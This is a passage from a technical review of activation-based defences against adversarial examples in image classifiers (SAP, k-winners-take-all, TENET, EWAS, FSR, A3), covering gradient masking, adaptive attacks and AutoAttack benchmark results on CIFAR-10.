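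The adversarially trained network thus became far less robust than an ordinary ReLU network with the same training. Tramèr and colleagues attribute such results to the fact that adversarial training works only if the attack used in training reliably finds adversarial examples. If a defence prevents the attack from finding them, the network isn't trained on them.

The original paper used adversarial images made on another network to try to rule out masking. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such transfer attacks are often weak, because two networks with the same architecture can have very different internal representations. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that the original tests did not include an attacker who has the full training set and can also query the network.

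### Why SAP misled attackers

SAP randomly samples activations on every pass, so the gradient from a single pass is noisy. Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over ten passes at each attack step and reported that accuracy fell to 0% with a perturbation budget of 0.031 (about 8/255).

That attack targeted a faulty copy of the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that SAP is supposed to average its predictions over many passes, but the copy used only one. To keep clean accuracy at about 83%, the copy had to draw twice as many activations as SAP prescribes, which weakened the defence. Against a correct version with 100 passes, the attack produced the chosen wrong class for fewer than half of the images, even after more than 10,000 steps.

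Dhillon and Carlini then noticed that adversarial images made on the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time. They built a new attack that runs each image through the network with SAP but computes the gradient as if SAP weren't there, and it reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

The rescaling in the table helps to explain why this works. Dhillon and colleagues note that if the rest of the network were linear, SAP's average output would exactly equal the undefended network's output. Real networks are not linear, but the two outputs are close enough for the undefended network's gradient to be a good guide for the attacker. SAP's apparent robustness came from noise in the attacker's calculations, so the earlier comparison with dropout is poor evidence about large activations.

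### The same networks under weak and strong attacks

Bai and colleagues tested both defences with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 while developing CAS. Their k-winners-take-all network kept the largest 20% of values in each layer. The strong attack in the last column averages gradients, as Tramèr and colleagues did to attack k-winners-take-all and Athalye and colleagues did to attack SAP.

| Defence | Clean images | PGD-20 | Attack with averaged gradients |
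|---|---|---|---|
| K-winners-take-all | 76.48% | 50.72% | 16.72% |
| SAP | 79.13% | 46.35% | 19.98% |

Under PGD-20, both defences looked about as good as adversarial training alone, which scored 46.50% in the same paper. But adversarial training alone scored 41.90% under AutoAttack, so both defences appear to have made the network considerably weaker. The figures in the last column are probably still too high, since other attacks brought accuracy with both defences close to zero, though on different networks.

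Bai and colleagues attribute the failures of both SAP and k-winners-take-all to randomness in the activations. This is right for SAP, but k-winners-take-all is deterministic. Its activations jump as the input changes, and these jumps resemble noise to an attacker who takes small steps.

They also counted how often each channel in the penultimate layer was active. Neither defence kept normally quiet channels inactive. Under attack, many channels ranked from about 350 to 500 became active with k-winners-take-all, and many from about 380 to 500 became active with SAP. This makes sense because both defences select activations by their size on the image they receive, so they treat a quiet channel's activation like any other large one once an attack has raised it.

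### Damping the strongest responses in training

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Group-wise Inhibition based Feature Regularization for Robust Classification*, argue instead that networks rely mainly on the most distinctive parts of an object and make little use of other useful features, so they have too little evidence when an image is degraded. Their method, TENET, suppresses the strongest evidence during training so the network must learn from the rest.

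Each training step has two passes. After the first, TENET sorts a layer's channels into six groups with similar activation patterns. It then calculates each channel's weight wⱼ, the gradient of the predicted class's score averaged over all positions. For each group, it averages the weighted channels into one map:

m = average of wⱼ · aⱼ over the channels in the group

where aⱼ is the channel's grid of activations. The mask for a group with positive average weight is

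mask = 1 / (1 + exp(m))

at each position. Where m is 4, the mask is 0.02 and nearly removes the activations. Where m is 0, the mask is 0.5, and where m is −1, it is 0.73. As the formula is written, a group whose average weight is zero or negative gets a mask of zero and disappears completely.

In the second pass, the network classifies the masked activations. The training loss combines the ordinary loss with a tenth of the loss on this second prediction and a small penalty for overlap between groups. After training, the network runs without masks.

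TENET damps activations that contribute strongly to the predicted class, which may not be the largest. A channel with a high activation and a gradient near zero has little effect on m. The product of gradient and activation is close to the Taylor score used in pruning, so the results are better evidence about contribution than about activation size.

The method improved ordinary classification, raising mean average precision from 77.1% to 82.3% on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs that can each contain several kinds of object. Masking channels without grouping them gave 81.2%, so most of the gain came from the damping.

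### Attacks and corruptions tested separately

Liu and colleagues tested robustness to attacks with a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR-10. The table converts their error rates to accuracies.

| Training | Attack and budget | Without TENET | With TENET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step, 8/255 | 27.19% | 38.95% |
| Ordinary | PGD-7, 4/255 | 5.85% | 8.72% |
| Adversarial | One step, 8/255 | 63.63% | 68.25% |
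| Adversarial | PGD-7, 4/255 | 77.39% | 79.93% |
| Adversarial | PGD-100, 8/255 | 57.18% | 62.93% |

With ordinary training, TENET gained almost 12 points against a single-step attack but only 3 points against a seven-step attack with half the budget. Damping strong evidence therefore does almost nothing to stop an iterative attack unless the network is also adversarially trained.

The gain of 5.75 points under PGD-100 is larger, but it shrinks to about 2 points on CIFAR-100. Liu and colleagues tested only the one-step attack and PGD, not AutoAttack, and they do not report the clean accuracy of their adversarially trained networks. The finished network has no mask, so it doesn't obstruct an attacker the way SAP did. Training could still have made the gradients less useful to an attacker, and AutoAttack would be a better check for this.

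Damping with TENET helps against ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, but much less than training on varied images does. On CIFAR-10, TENET reduced the average error under these corruptions from 29.88% to 26.46%. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each image, reduced it to 13.32%, and the two together reached 12.31%. Adding TENET to AugMix also reduced errors slightly on corrupted ImageNet images.

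Spreading evidence over more channels does not always protect a network from attack. Suppose one network gets a margin of 4 from a single channel, and another gets 1 from each of four channels. If something removes one of these channels, the first network loses its whole margin and the second keeps 3. But an attacker who can lower every channel's contribution by 1 leaves the first network with 3 and the second with nothing. Which network is safer depends on how far the attacker can move many channels at once. Leavitt and Morcos's finding that more selective networks held up better under PGD fits this reasoning, though possible gradient masking weakens that result.

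### Later versions and AutoAttack

Some later defences that select winners have very high reported robustness. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, divide each layer into small blocks of competing units. In each block, the network picks one winner at random and sets the others to zero. *Rethinking Bayesian Learning for Data Analysis* (2022) gives AutoAttack accuracies of 74.71% to 82.60% for such networks after adversarial training. The highest figure is almost 17 points above the best competing method.

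According to the same paper, the output can change each time the network runs, which "obstructs the attacker". The same property inflated SAP's results. The networks also did well when the attack averaged over random draws, but so did the correct version of SAP until Dhillon and Carlini changed how they computed the gradient. The 82.60% is therefore only an upper limit, and attacking these networks with a similarly changed gradient computation would be a more informative test.

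Recent work on limiting large activations makes more modest, more credible claims. *RCR-AF* (2025) proposes a smooth activation function whose output has an upper bound. Adversarially trained networks that used it were more robust under AutoAttack than those that used ReLU, GELU or Swish. GELU and Swish are also smooth, so smoothness alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But the new function also controls the network's complexity in other ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the upper bound.

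*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports better AutoAttack results for its method than for the other add-on defences in its comparison. Because the method amplifies some activations and attenuates others, these results don't show whether it is better to keep or damp large activations.

### Large on the clean image or on the attacked one

A k-winners-take-all network with γ = 0.1 classifies images using only the largest tenth of the values in each layer, but Tramèr and colleagues made it misclassify almost every test image. Those largest values must therefore have led to the wrong class, which is direct evidence that large activations are unreliable on images an attacker has altered.

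The largest activations are still useful evidence on clean images. With ordinary training, the same kind of network, which keeps only the largest tenth of its values, classified 89.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 92.9% with a ReLU. Those values can carry nearly all the information needed, at least in a network trained to rely on them. But a defence can't use the ranking from the clean image, because it receives only the attacked one.

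SAP's failure is weaker evidence about large activations, because SAP also preserves the average value of small ones. It was also added to networks that had not been trained to work with it. *Neuro-Inspired Deep Neural Networks with Sparse, Strong Activations* (2022) instead trains a network's early layers to produce a few strong responses, making it a better starting point for testing whether such responses can be made reliable.

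These failures also do not show that large activations are more vulnerable than small ones. K-winners-take-all removed small activations, but it also introduced sudden jumps that may have created new adversarial examples. A cleaner experiment would fade out small activations smoothly, so that gradients stay useful, and compare the result with a network that keeps the same number of activations, chosen without regard to size. Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether k-winners-take-all can be made smooth, and they do not claim that the techniques they broke have no merit.

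## Defences that rescale activations, and how these defences test in 2026

CAS and CIFS multiply each channel by a single number and nearly switch some channels off. Several later defences adjust activations instead of removing them, on the grounds that switching off a channel discards useful information, either because an attack alters only part of the channel or because an altered channel still contains evidence about the true class. In a 2026 comparison on CIFAR-10, two of these later defences raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 under AutoAttack by 1.6 and 3.0 percentage points, while CAS and CIFS lowered it slightly.

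### Rescaling parts of a channel

In the last block of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, each channel is a four-by-four grid, and CAS multiplies all 16 values by the same number. *Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks Using Element-Wise Activation Scaling* reports that attacks change only some of the values in an activation. It proposes EWAS, which gives each value its own multiplier.

Suppose an attack raises one value in a channel from 0 to 8 and leaves the other 15 at 1. Multiplying the whole channel by 0.1 cuts the false response to 0.8 but also shrinks the 15 genuine values to 0.1. A separate multiplier for each value could remove the false response and keep the rest. However, EWAS uses the same multipliers for every image it assigns to a class, so this works only if attacks on that class tend to disturb the same positions.

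EWAS works like CAS but with a finer mask. It also takes its multipliers from an auxiliary classifier, so it has the same weakness, and its results show signs of gradient masking. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 with EWAS correctly classified 84.73% of clean images, 64.84% of images attacked with PGD-20 and 82.35% of images attacked with C&W. Both attacks had the same budget, so for at least 17% of the images, PGD-20 found an adversarial example and C&W did not.

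The results also depend heavily on λ, the weight of the auxiliary classifier's loss in training. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 lowered accuracy under C&W from 82.35% to 49.3%, while clean accuracy fell by only about 1 point. The attack used in training gives the auxiliary loss the same weight λ. If the test attacks do too, those with λ = 0.01 give the auxiliary loss almost no weight, and Yan and colleagues found that CAS looked strongest under that kind of attack.

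The EWAS preprint reports 63.22% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the test used only two of AutoAttack's four component attacks. The figure is probably far too high, as is the CAS figure from the same test. The idea that attacks disturb only parts of a channel may still be right, but these results don't show that correcting those parts makes a network robust.

### Do disturbed activations still carry class information?

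Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, object to suppression for a different reason. They argue that even the activations that cause an error contain evidence about the true class, which a network could recover with the right adjustment.

They base this on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, who define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. For two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and with f scaled to average zero, the definitions are

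useful: average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

robustly useful: average of the lowest y · f(x + δ) that any permitted perturbation δ can produce ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful non-robust feature predicts the class on clean images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse the prediction.

To test whether such features are enough for classification, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a normally trained network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They relabelled the image with that class, so most labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data.

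A little robust information could have leaked into the random labels. In a second version, Ilyas and colleagues used one fixed target class for each original class, so that robust features pointed to the wrong answer on the test set. Accuracy was still 43.7%.

Non-robust features therefore carry a lot of class information on clean images, but a defence can't necessarily recover it from attacked ones. Suppose a feature is +1 on cats and −1 on dogs, and an attacker can always flip its sign. A defence that flipped the sign back would correct every attacked image, but it would misclassify clean ones, so the attacker could cause errors by leaving images unchanged. Adjusting a feature can help only if the attacker has limited control over it.

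Another reason not to remove whole channels is that one channel may mix reliable and unreliable evidence. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many non-robust features respond to small parts of the patterns that robust features detect, such as a cat's whiskers. They trained networks on images relabelled in the second way, then tested the networks on images built to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses.

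If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, accuracy should have been below chance. On CIFAR-10 it was between 11.1% and 14.3%, barely above chance (10%). On a nine-class version of ImageNet it was between 21.8% and 24.4%, about twice chance, so the evidence for overlap is much stronger there.

### Classifying from "robust" and "non-robust" channels

Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, tested channels directly by adding random noise to each one in the last convolutional layer of an adversarially trained network. For each image, they adjusted the amount of noise in each channel to keep the prediction of the true class accurate, and penalised amounts that differed from the channel's natural variation.

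They called a channel robust if its noise ended up above a set threshold, and non-robust otherwise. They then set one group to zero and classified the image using only the other. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

| Images | All channels | "Robust" channels only | "Non-robust" channels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.73% | 99.87% | 34.82% |
| PGD | 44.71% | 99.38% | 20.64% |
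| C&W | 40.32% | 99.85% | 13.66% |

The method in the middle column gets nearly perfect results, but it chooses channels using each image's true label, which a real defence wouldn't have. Using the label probably explains how part of the network can be 20 points more accurate on clean images than the whole network. In the four-channel example, anyone who knows the true class can get the right answer by keeping channels 1 and 2 and dropping channels 3 and 4.

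The last column is more useful because it supports the claim that the non-robust channels carry class information. These channels classify clean images with accuracy well above the 10% expected by chance, even though the selection has probably removed the channels that best support the true class.

Under attack, however, these channels mainly carry evidence for the wrong class. When Kim, Lee and Ro repeated the split on PGD images that had fooled the model, the non-robust channels alone gave the attack's wrong class 93.43% of the time.

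The robust channels were also vulnerable to attack. Kim, Lee and Ro designed an attack that also strengthens the gradients of the non-robust channels, and it reduced the VGG-16's accuracy to 27.4%. Strengthening the gradients of the robust channels instead reduced it to 35.9%. The attack penalises large perturbations but sets no fixed limit on each pixel, so these figures aren't comparable with results from attacks that do. Still, the small difference between them suggests that an attacker can exploit either group.

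### Separating and recalibrating activations

Kim, Cho and colleagues turned their argument into a module called Feature Separation and Recalibration (FSR), which they place after the last block of a ResNet-18. It works on single activations, like EWAS, but computes a new mask for every image:

1. A small network gives each activation a robustness score. A mask m, with values close to 0 or 1, splits the activations f into a robust part, m · f, and a non-robust part, (1 − m) · f.
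2. During training, an auxiliary classifier must predict the true class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the non-robust part. This teaches the first network how to split the activations.
3. A second small network computes a correction for the non-robust part. It learns to make the auxiliary classifier predict the true class from the corrected activations.
4. The module adds the robust and corrected parts together and passes the sum to the next layer.

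To see what each part contributes, Kim and colleagues passed them on separately. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.

| Activations passed on | AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no module | 44.11% |
| Non-robust part, uncorrected | 28.39% |
| Non-robust part, corrected | 44.52% |
| Robust part | 45.82% |
| Robust and corrected parts together | 46.41% |

The uncorrected part scores well above chance, although its training pushed it towards the wrong class. The correction raises its accuracy by 16 points. But adding the corrected part to the robust part raises accuracy by only 0.6 points, so most of the information the correction recovers is probably already in the robust part.

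The correction may also create new evidence instead of recovering lost evidence, because the second network adds several convolutional layers. Kim and colleagues trained a version that corrected all the activations without splitting them. It reached 45.47%, and its gain over the ordinary network was more than half as large as FSR's. A control with the same number of extra layers but no special training would show how much of the gain comes from size alone.

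In one control experiment, they tested whether activation size indicates vulnerability by replacing the learned scores with simpler ways of choosing which activations to correct (*Supplementary Materials*, 2023). They counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all four attacks: a one-step attack, PGD-20, PGD-100 and C&W.

| Activations corrected | Accuracy under the worst of four attacks |
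|---|---|
| None (no module) | 45.51% |
| The lowest activations | 46.42% |
| Random activations | 46.77% |
| All activations | 47.60% |
| Those with low learned robustness scores | 48.34% |

Correcting the lowest activations worked no better than correcting activations chosen at random, so low activation is a poor guide to which activations need correcting, at least in this network. The experiment did not test correcting the highest activations.

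*Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) applies the same reasoning to fine detail. Attacks mainly disturb the high-frequency part of a network's features, and some defences filter that part out. Because it also contains useful evidence, this method adjusts it with a small convolutional network and adds it back.

### How A3 rescales channels

Gonçalves and colleagues question whether FSR's extra networks explain anything, since these networks resemble the layers already in the classifier. Their own module, Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), uses one learned matrix and a fixed formula. It adds 0.27 million parameters to a ResNet-18, compared with 1.26 million for FSR.

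A3 first multiplies the 512 pooled activations by the learned matrix to get one number per channel, and turns these into a mask m with values close to 0 or 1. It then adds up the absolute activations over the whole layer (s₁) and over the masked channels, those with m near 1 (s₂). The scaling factor is

f = ln(1 + s₂) / ln(1 + s₁)

The module multiplies masked channels by 1 − f and the others by f. During training, it also makes an amplified copy by multiplying masked channels by 1 + f and the others by 2 − f.

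If the layer's total activation is 1,000 and the masked channels account for 300, f is 0.83. In the normal, attenuating mode, masked channels keep 17% of their activation and the others keep 83%, so the masked channels lose most of their influence. In the amplified copy, masked channels are multiplied by 1.83 and the others by 1.17, so the masked channels gain influence.

The module uses a learned matrix to determine which channels to mask and activation size to determine how strongly to damp them. If the masked channels accounted for only about 3% of the total, f would be about 0.5. The module would then halve every channel, so the mask wouldn't change their relative influence. A3 therefore doesn't test whether large activations are more or less reliable than small ones.

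Training uses the amplified copy as an example of what to avoid. One loss penalises the network if its error on the attenuated version of an attacked image is larger than its error on the amplified copy. Another pulls the class scores of the attenuated attacked image towards those of the attenuated clean image and away from those of the amplified copy. Removing the first loss lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.28% to 45.41%.

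CAS and CIFS aimed to make activations on attacked images more like those on clean images. A3 does the opposite. In a network trained with A3, attacked images produce a distinct group of low activations that clean images don't, and the module pushes them close to zero. EWAS also made clean and attacked activations less alike. If A3's gain under AutoAttack is real, a defence can improve robustness without removing the mismatch that Bai and colleagues observed.

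### The 2026 comparison

Gonçalves and colleagues tested A3 against earlier modules, using each module's original code and recommended settings. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. The comparison did not include EWAS.

| Module | Clean images | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 49.12% | 44.28% |
| CAS | 82.45% | 50.02% | 43.40% |
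| CIFS | 80.62% | 51.30% | 43.65% |
| FSR | 82.78% | 51.45% | 45.92% |
| A3 | 84.37% | 58.66% | 47.28% |

Every module improves accuracy under PGD-20, but only FSR and A3 improve it under AutoAttack. CAS and CIFS also reduce accuracy on clean images. A3 reduces clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, and FSR reduces it by 2.3.

The failure of CAS and CIFS extends beyond this network. Gonçalves and colleagues tested 18 combinations of two networks, three datasets and three kinds of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, CAS and CIFS both scored below the same network without a module in all 18 combinations, while A3 scored 0.9 to 4.3 points above it in all 18. FSR had mixed results and sometimes scored below the plain network, especially on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

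Kim and colleagues reached a similar result for CAS and CIFS in 2023. In their tests, accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.11% with no module, 44.23% with CAS and 43.94% with CIFS.

A3's gain is modest compared with other ways of improving robustness. Switching from ordinary adversarial training to TRADES, without adding a module, raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.28% to 46.98%, almost as large a gain as A3's. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, the CIFAR-10 record had passed 72% by 2024. The leading networks are much larger than a ResNet-18 and use extra training data, so most of the difference is unrelated to rescaling channels.

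Some of A3's gain may also come from preventing the usual loss of robustness late in training, which seems to explain most of the gain from CIFS. Reporting each module's robustness at its best epoch would test this.

### Why A3 gains more under PGD than under AutoAttack

A3 gains 9.5 points under PGD-20 but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. The difference suggests that the module makes the network somewhat more robust but also makes PGD less effective. Gonçalves and colleagues helped separate these effects by taking the network trained with A3 and changing only what the module did at test time.

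| Module at test time | Clean images | PGD-20 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained without A3 | 85.04% | 49.12% | 48.19% | 44.28% |
| Amplifying | 84.16% | 50.38% | 50.69% | 45.92% |
| Masked channels removed | 85.04% | 51.02% | 51.22% | 46.55% |
| Switched off | 85.11% | 51.56% | 51.62% | 46.72% |
| Attenuating (normal use) | 84.37% | 58.66% | 52.33% | 47.28% |

With the module switched off, the network keeps 2.4 of the 3.0 points it gained under AutoAttack, so most of the gain comes from the training and only 0.6 points come from the rescaling. Under PGD-20, rescaling adds 7.1 points. If it protected the network as well as that result suggests, it should also have added much more under C&W and AutoAttack.

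Even the amplifying mode, which is meant to strengthen harmful signals, leaves the network more robust than one trained without A3. Neither amplifying nor removing the masked channels changes AutoAttack accuracy by more than 0.8 points, so they can't be the main source of vulnerability in this network.

The same experiment bears on the objection that suppressing whole channels discards class information. The masked channels do contain such information, since they classify 32.4% of clean images correctly on their own. But removing them entirely, rather than attenuating them, lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points and slightly improves clean accuracy, so the network barely relies on that information in this case.

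The gap between attacks may come from PGD's loss, cross-entropy, which depends on the size of the class scores as well as their order. If "cat" scores 3 and "dog" scores 1, halving both scores raises the loss on a cat picture from 0.13 to 0.31 without changing the prediction. A3's multipliers change with the image, so PGD could waste part of its budget on shrinking the scores. AutoAttack includes a loss that such changes in scale don't affect. This explanation is incomplete, because halving the scores also reduces the margin that the C&W attack minimises, yet A3 gained much less under C&W.

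### Randomness in the mask

Another possible cause is random noise in the mask. Both FSR and A3 use a technique called Gumbel-softmax, which produces nearly binary masks but still lets gradients through. If z is the number that A3's matrix assigns to a channel, the formula simplifies to

m = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 · (z + g₁ − g₂)))

where g₁ and g₂ are random draws. Without the noise, a channel with z = 1 always gets a mask value close to 1. With the noise, its value falls on the side of 1 about 73% of the time and on the side of 0 otherwise. An attacker would then compute each gradient for a different set of masked channels, much as with SAP.

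Kim and colleagues set both draws to the same constant at test time, so the draws cancel out and FSR is deterministic. Gonçalves and colleagues do not say whether they do the same, so A3's mask may be random at test time.

A version of A3 trained with a fixed threshold instead of the random mask scored 52.23% under PGD-20 and 46.83% under AutoAttack, 3.1 and 2.6 points above the plain network. The difference between the two gains almost disappears without the random mask, which fits the idea that the mask misleads PGD. This isn't proof, because changing the mask also changed the training. In FSR, by contrast, replacing the mask with a binary one lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 46.41% to 44.26%, nearly down to that of a network without the module.

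Gonçalves and colleagues checked A3 for gradient masking in three ways. Accuracy fell as PGD took more steps and as the budget grew, and AutoAttack's one gradient-free attack was weaker than its other three. CAS also passed the budget check, so passing such checks does not rule out masking.

An adaptive attack would be more informative. The attacker could average gradients over many random masks, or compute them with the module switched off, as Dhillon and Carlini did to break SAP. The attacker could also try to make the mask cover the channels that support the true class. *LAFEAT* (2021) describes an attack that used a network's hidden features and beat the strongest existing attacks on a wide range of defences, which is a reason to try attacks on internal activations. Until A3 has faced attacks of this kind, its 47.28% is an upper limit on its robustness.
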